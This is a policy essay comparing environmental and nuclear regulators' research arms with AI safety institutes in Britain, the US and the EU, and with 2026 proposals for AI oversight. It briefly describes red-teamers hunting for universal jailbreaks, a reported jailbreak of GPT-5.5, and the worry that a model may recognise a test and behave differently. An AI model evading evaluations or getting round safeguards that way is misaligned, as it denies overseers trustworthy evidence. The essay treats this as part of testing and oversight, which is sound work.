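The old office closed in the spring of 2026. Bogardus (2026), in *Where the ‘Fork’ took a bite out of EPA*, counted 456 employees who had accepted the administration's offer to resign with pay, about 30% of the office's positions. Hundreds of others moved to the programme offices. The new office has about 500 staff, a third of the old one's workforce. The last 124 people received new assignments in April, and the EPA told about 35 of them to relocate. The agency insists that it laid nobody off from the research office in the reorganisation, but that does not rule out the loss of a large part of the office's experienced staff.

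Some work continues in new places. According to the EPA, the laboratory that exposed volunteers to pollution moved to another site because its lease had run out, and research on methane leaks now takes place in the air office. In February the future of IRIS was unclear. Mulkey (2026) reported in *EPA’s cancer-risk data has gone dark* that by August the EPA was still publishing data on toxic air pollutants such as benzene, but without the estimates of cancer risk that used to come with them.

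EPA scientists published 61 peer-reviewed papers in 2026 up to early May, compared with 339 in all of 2024, according to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group. At that rate the agency would publish around 180 this year, a little over half the 2024 total. Papers take a year or more to write and publish, so the full effect of the departures may not have appeared yet. Gwinn said in June that it was too early to tell whether science at the EPA had got better or worse.

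In November, The Florida Specifier's *EPA's Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solution One Year After Reset* reported that the new office was headed by Teresa Booeshaghi, a former deputy director in Florida's waste management division. *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026), from the EPA Office of Inspector General, lists the restructuring among the agency's six most serious challenges.

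### Inside, beside or dispersed

France's IRSN and Japan's JNES were both separate from the regulators they advised, but only IRSN seems to have made its regulator better informed. IRSN was three times the size of the authority it advised, did its own research and published its opinions. JNES worked for officials who often could not judge its advice and who belonged to a ministry that wanted reactors running. Japan had good reason to move its experts into the regulator, which knew too little to benefit much from keeping them separate.

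France had less to gain from a merger, because its regulator already got good advice, and it had more to lose. IRSN was candid largely because it had a duty to publish, and ASNR could keep publishing without being split in two again. Outsiders can check whether it does by counting how many expert opinions ASNR publishes each year, how many come out before the decision, and how many recommend something that the board then rejects. If the last number falls to zero, either the experts and the board now agree on everything or their disagreements are no longer public.

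ASNR could also follow the NRC, whose research director can go directly to the commissioners. That access makes it harder for a licensing manager to silence the director, but it gives little protection when the pressure comes from the agency's leaders, as it does at the EPA.

The EPA's scientists are now closer to the rule-writers, as its leaders wanted, but the agency lost hundreds of researchers at the same time and put much of the remaining research under political approval, so nobody will be able to tell whether dispersal alone would have worked. The agency must still review its air quality standards, and the law on toxic chemicals still requires it to use the best available science. The inspector general counts more than 70,000 chemicals in commerce and nearly 800 pesticides that were due for review by October 2026. With fewer toxicologists, the EPA will probably rely more on studies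 that manufacturers supply, so its dependence on industry could grow without any change to the rules.

France and Japan continued to employ most of their experts, so either country could separate them from the regulator again. A future EPA administrator could cancel the "no surprises" memo in a day, but replacing lost scientific expertise can take years (*Don’t Rebuild the EPA We Had. Build the One We Need*, Observer, 2026).

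## AI safety institutes compared with these agencies

In 2026 the EPA began requiring political approval for much of its remaining research, and the White House began informally supervising the US government's AI testing centre. The centre is one of the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and neither can stop a developer from releasing a model. The European Union's AI Office can, but it is new and does little research of its own.

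*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Araujo, Fort and Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes what the first British, American and Japanese institutes had in common. All three had technical staff inside government, a mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. They focused on evaluations, but also did research, helped write standards and cooperated with other countries. Some critics thought the institutes were too specialised, or feared that they would duplicate the work of existing bodies.

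### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus more towards crime and national security. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), called the change a "reset".

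The institute has run on about £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

An evaluation usually goes like this:

1. The developer gives the institute access to a model, often before launch. Some developers also supply a version with weaker safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them.
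2. Staff set the model tasks that would matter in an attack, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and compare its results with those of human experts.
3. Other staff try to defeat the safeguards. They look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets the model to answer a whole range of harmful requests.
4. The institute sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. It publishes some of them.

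The AI Security Institute also does research that isn't tied to any launch. It describes its work as understanding the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and developing ways to reduce the risks. Its staff have run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*, and have written free software that other evaluators use. Through its Alignment Project, it also provides outside scientists with funding for research on how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The project opened in 2025 with about £15 million from backers including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

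The institute has no legal powers, so it can't require developers to provide a model or act on a finding. A House of Commons committee concluded that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation and its ability to recruit, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026).

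### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US AI Safety Institute, which belonged to NIST, also dates from November 2023. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

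In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. These details come from Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also cites two former officials as saying that the centre's staff now informally answer to an office of the White House.

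CNA, citing The Information, reports that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

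Critics fear that officials will change or bury findings to suit the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and CAISI has no founding statute to protect it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

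Also in June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave part of the testing to national security agencies. They are building a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber abilities. When a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers to hand it over for up to 30 days, before the first outside partners get it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. NIST's trouble with the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator began with a similar reliance on the NSA, but that standard was published, so outside cryptographers could find the flaw.

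### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It had around 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on matters other than safety. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

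Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so the Commission can only act on evidence it has gathered or received.

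The Office buys much of its technical expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. It can also draw on the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre. The Office has powers that the British institute lacks, but fewer scientists of its own. It has been enforcing the rules for only a few months, so it is too early to judge whether it can use its powers well without hiring more.

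### The five questions applied

| Question | UK institute | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | Its leaders, within ministers' priorities | The Commerce Department and, increasingly, the White House | The Commission, within the AI Act |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, with some private money for outside grants | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, through the EU budget |
| Who owns the models and computers? | Developers own the closed models; the institute can use public supercomputers | Developers own the closed models | Developers own the closed models, but the Office can demand access |
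| Do results bind decisions? | No | No | They can support an order or a fine |
| Who reviews the work? | Journal referees, committees of MPs | Congress, with few recent publications to examine | A panel of independent scientists; EU courts can overturn decisions |

In practice, much of an AI safety institute's agenda depends on developers' launch dates, as the NRC's research depends on utilities' applications. An institute that gets a model three weeks before launch can run its existing tests but has little time to develop new ones.

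None of the three bodies charges fees, so they avoid the negotiations that give drug companies influence over the FDA every five years. Companies can still support this work in other ways. The new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Credits cost a developer less than their face value, so these figures overstate the companies' share. But a laboratory that builds its methods around two companies' products will find it awkward to lose their goodwill.

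All three are weakest on the last row of the table. No outside committee regularly reviews whether the British or American body is studying the right things, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did for the NRC until the agency moved to end those reviews. Such a committee would cost very little, but it would probably need members from the AI companies, and it would have to publish all its members' interests.

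### What carries over from the older agencies

An AI institute can check a developer's claims much as the NRC checks a utility's calculations. The Commons committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) mentions an outside check in which the UK institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. The institute did not need a theory of why the model failed, because one working attack refutes a claim that the safeguards hold.

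A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs of a task. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for p = 1 in 1,000 and n = 3,000 is about 5%. So 3,000 clean runs let the tester say, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If people gave the model a million such tasks a day, it could still fail nearly a thousand times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in use, which is doubtful for a model that may be able to recognise a test.

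Secret test data is also useful to AI safety institutes, and it matters even more than in NIST's face recognition tests, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can include any published test. NIST ran the face recognition programs on its own computers, whereas an institute that tests a model through the developer's servers sends its secret questions to the developer and has to trust a promise not to keep them. Running the model on government machines would solve this, but it would make the institute responsible for guarding some of the most valuable software in the world.

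Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures anything useful. An institute could publish its methods, error rates and a few sample questions, and give the full set of questions to a second assessor.

The older agencies' trouble keeping experts is already visible in AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource, and most of them now work for companies. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves when the NSA offered it a flawed standard, and a testing centre that loses two directors in a year could easily be left with a similar gap in expertise. In-house research might help keep specialists, though the FDA's experience makes that uncertain.

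### What may not carry over

Nuclear researchers could heat cladding until it turned brittle and write the temperature into a rule. AI has no settled physics of failure, and nobody can calculate from a model's design when it will help a terrorist or deceive its operators. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, models soon reach the top score on the standard tests, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and there are no agreed standards for turning a result into a decision. Agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, are even harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, points out that an agent can book the right flight but make a huge mistake on the way, and a tester who checks only the booking will miss it.

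Companies are proposing yardsticks of their own. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words or word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. The measure is continuous, so models don't reach its limit as quickly as they reach a perfect score on an exam. To compare two models, someone has to choose the text, make sure that neither model has trained on it, and correct for differences in how they split up text. NIST would be well suited to supplying this hidden text. But perplexity doesn't show what a model will do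 with its ability, and OpenAI itself wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

AI's lack of an equivalent to physics could be a reason to do more research. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission couldn't predict where emergency cooling water would go, and large experiments eventually answered much of that question. But water and steam obey the same laws in every reactor, while results from one AI model may not apply to the next.

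AI developers also own the models to be tested and have most of the expertise. The same was true of Boeing and Airbus, but the FAA could buy a retired 747. The closest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, which anyone can download to study its internals. The AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. So researchers without access to the newest closed models can still study something nearly as capable, though they can't learn from it how a particular company's safeguards work.

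Companies decide on access to closed models one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, because the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. They would leave audits of a company's management and security, and tests that need only ordinary access, mostly to private auditors under public oversight. They also think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISSI's entire budget would pay for 40 people.

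Another difference is how quickly products are replaced. The FAA issued a rule on fuel tanks twelve years after the explosion of Flight 800, and the Boeing 747 was still flying. AI developers replace their best models within months, so a three-year study of one model's weaknesses would end after people had stopped using it. Methods stay useful longer than results because a good procedure for finding jailbreaks can be run on every new model, just as the FDA's methods for testing shock-wave machines can be applied to each new machine.

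No licence depends on an AI safety institute's findings. The NRC's experiments mattered because no utility could run a reactor without its approval. The AI Now Institute similarly concluded from its study of the FDA that the power to keep a product off the market also makes firms produce information about it. The US government can block an AI model in an emergency, but it has improvised when doing so. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Outsiders could not tell what evidence would have changed the decision.

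### A full research arm, or testing only

Supporters of a full research arm argue that if nobody yet knows how to test an AI model properly, an institute that only runs existing tests will soon be running bad ones. They can also point to the FAA, whose laboratory helped develop a remedy for exploding fuel tanks. An institute that only tests can report a jailbreak, but it must leave the remedy to the developer and take the developer's word about what is feasible. Schuett and colleagues' advice to build regulatory capacity early also supports the case for a research arm.

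The case for limiting institutes to testing is partly about money. AI companies spend far more on research than any institute could, and universities work on many of the same problems, so a small public budget may do more good if it goes to testing, the one task that companies shouldn't do for themselves. Research also needs more from the companies than testing does, including longer access, help from their engineers and sometimes their money. An institute that helped design a safeguard would later have to judge it, which is a mild version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. Taxpayers may also end up funding research that mostly benefits a few very rich firms. NIST's face recognition programme shows that measurement can be useful even when nobody explains the results.

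The two sides disagree mainly about whether someone else would do the research. Companies have commercial reasons to study how to prevent embarrassing model behavior, but less reason to study questions whose answers might delay a launch. University scientists don't have this conflict of interest, but they rarely get deep access to the newest models. A public body with access could fill this gap, which is largest in research on testing methods.

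The money argument depends on the size of the budget. The American centre, CAISI, has $10 million, close to the $8.75 million that the FAA's fire research programme received in 2025. The FAA programme achieved a lot because its questions were narrow and the answers stayed useful for decades. AI is a much wider subject, and CAISI couldn't run a broad research programme at its present size. The British institute can afford both research and testing. It also keeps part of its research at a distance by paying outsiders to do it, though having a developer among the funders weakens that protection.

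### Where the proposals of 2026 put the research

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposes a five-member commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) and cites the NRC and the EPA as models. The commission could investigate, demand reports, make rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license AI models or be funded by AI companies. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has also called for a body like the NRC.

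Sunstein gives the commission fact-finding powers but no research office. The first bill to create the NRC also left out a research office until a Senate committee objected. Without its own researchers, an AI commission would have to judge companies' evidence with whatever expertise it could borrow, perhaps from CAISI.

Such a commission would probably not be independent. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, notes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Gadinis would prefer a private standards board, with auditors who check that companies follow its rules, as in accounting. The international accounting board began in 1973 as a body run by the profession, and in 2001 its members became full-time and gave up their links to firms. But accountants have long known what a correct balance sheet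 looks like. An auditor can confirm that an AI developer ran the required tests, but someone still has to find out whether the tests work.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The analysis, co-written by former senior AI officials from NIST and the NSA, accepts this form of body but raises concerns about its funding. It compares the arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which before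 the financial crisis of 2008 took fees from the firms whose securities they rated.

Their remedy would split up the research. Only neutral money would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while the industry would pay for shared testing equipment. Evaluations would be a third, separate function. This answers the concern about the FDA's generic-drug programme, where manufacturers help choose the research questions. It does less about staffing, since both kinds of work need people the companies also want to hire. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is overseen by a government agency, and that AI has neither such laws nor such an agency. They want a new expert agency.

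Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October 2026, would have NIST write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophes. According to MeriTalk, government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need. This would fix the weakest part of the present arrangement, which is that NIST's testers see only what companies choose to show them. It would also move NIST closer to enforcement, and so to disputes like the one over AD-X2. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

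Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and in September 2026 committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators would see a model during training, when there is still time to change it. They resemble the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, except that they don't work for the company they evaluate. But the Associated Press notes that companies can limit what the evaluators see or send them away unless a law prevents it.

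A draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers would bring evaluators under the Commerce Department. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on reporting by Politico, says developers might pay these evaluators' salaries. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible, and Ramzanali and Lenhart say it has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Evaluators would need very good evidence to meet so high a threshold, which makes it more important who does the research. The published accounts of the bill don't mention a research programme.

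The Federation of American Scientists would leave the decisions under Executive Order 14409 to federal agencies but have outsiders check the evaluation standards. It suggests using the federally funded research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on developers. This could make them reluctant to contradict the NSA. The NRC has a similar problem with the Department of Energy's laboratories.

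The British committee's plan looks most like the old French system. A new statutory regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and prohibit a launch, while the AI Security Institute would stay separate and supply evidence. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept. The French arrangement worked partly because IRSN had to publish its opinions. If Parliament passes such a bill, it should give the institute the same duty, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

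### The charge that the NRC stifled its industry

Opponents of a nuclear-style commission argue that the NRC made reactors safe mainly by preventing anyone from building them. According to President Trump's 2025 order on the agency, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. AI developers could suffer more from such delays than utilities did, because a year's wait can make a model obsolete.

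The dates don't fit this story very well. The NRC opened in 1975, when growth in electricity demand had already slowed and borrowing was becoming expensive, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of a US reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules accounted for only part of the increase. Still, the NRC's faster reviews in 2026 suggest that some of the earlier delay was unnecessary.

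However, the objection is to licensing, and it applies less to research, which let the NRC relax its emergency cooling rule in 1988. A regulator that doesn't understand a technology will probably be slow or arbitrary, because it can't tell which of its requirements matter. An AI commission with licensing power and no scientists would be the most likely to prove the critics right.
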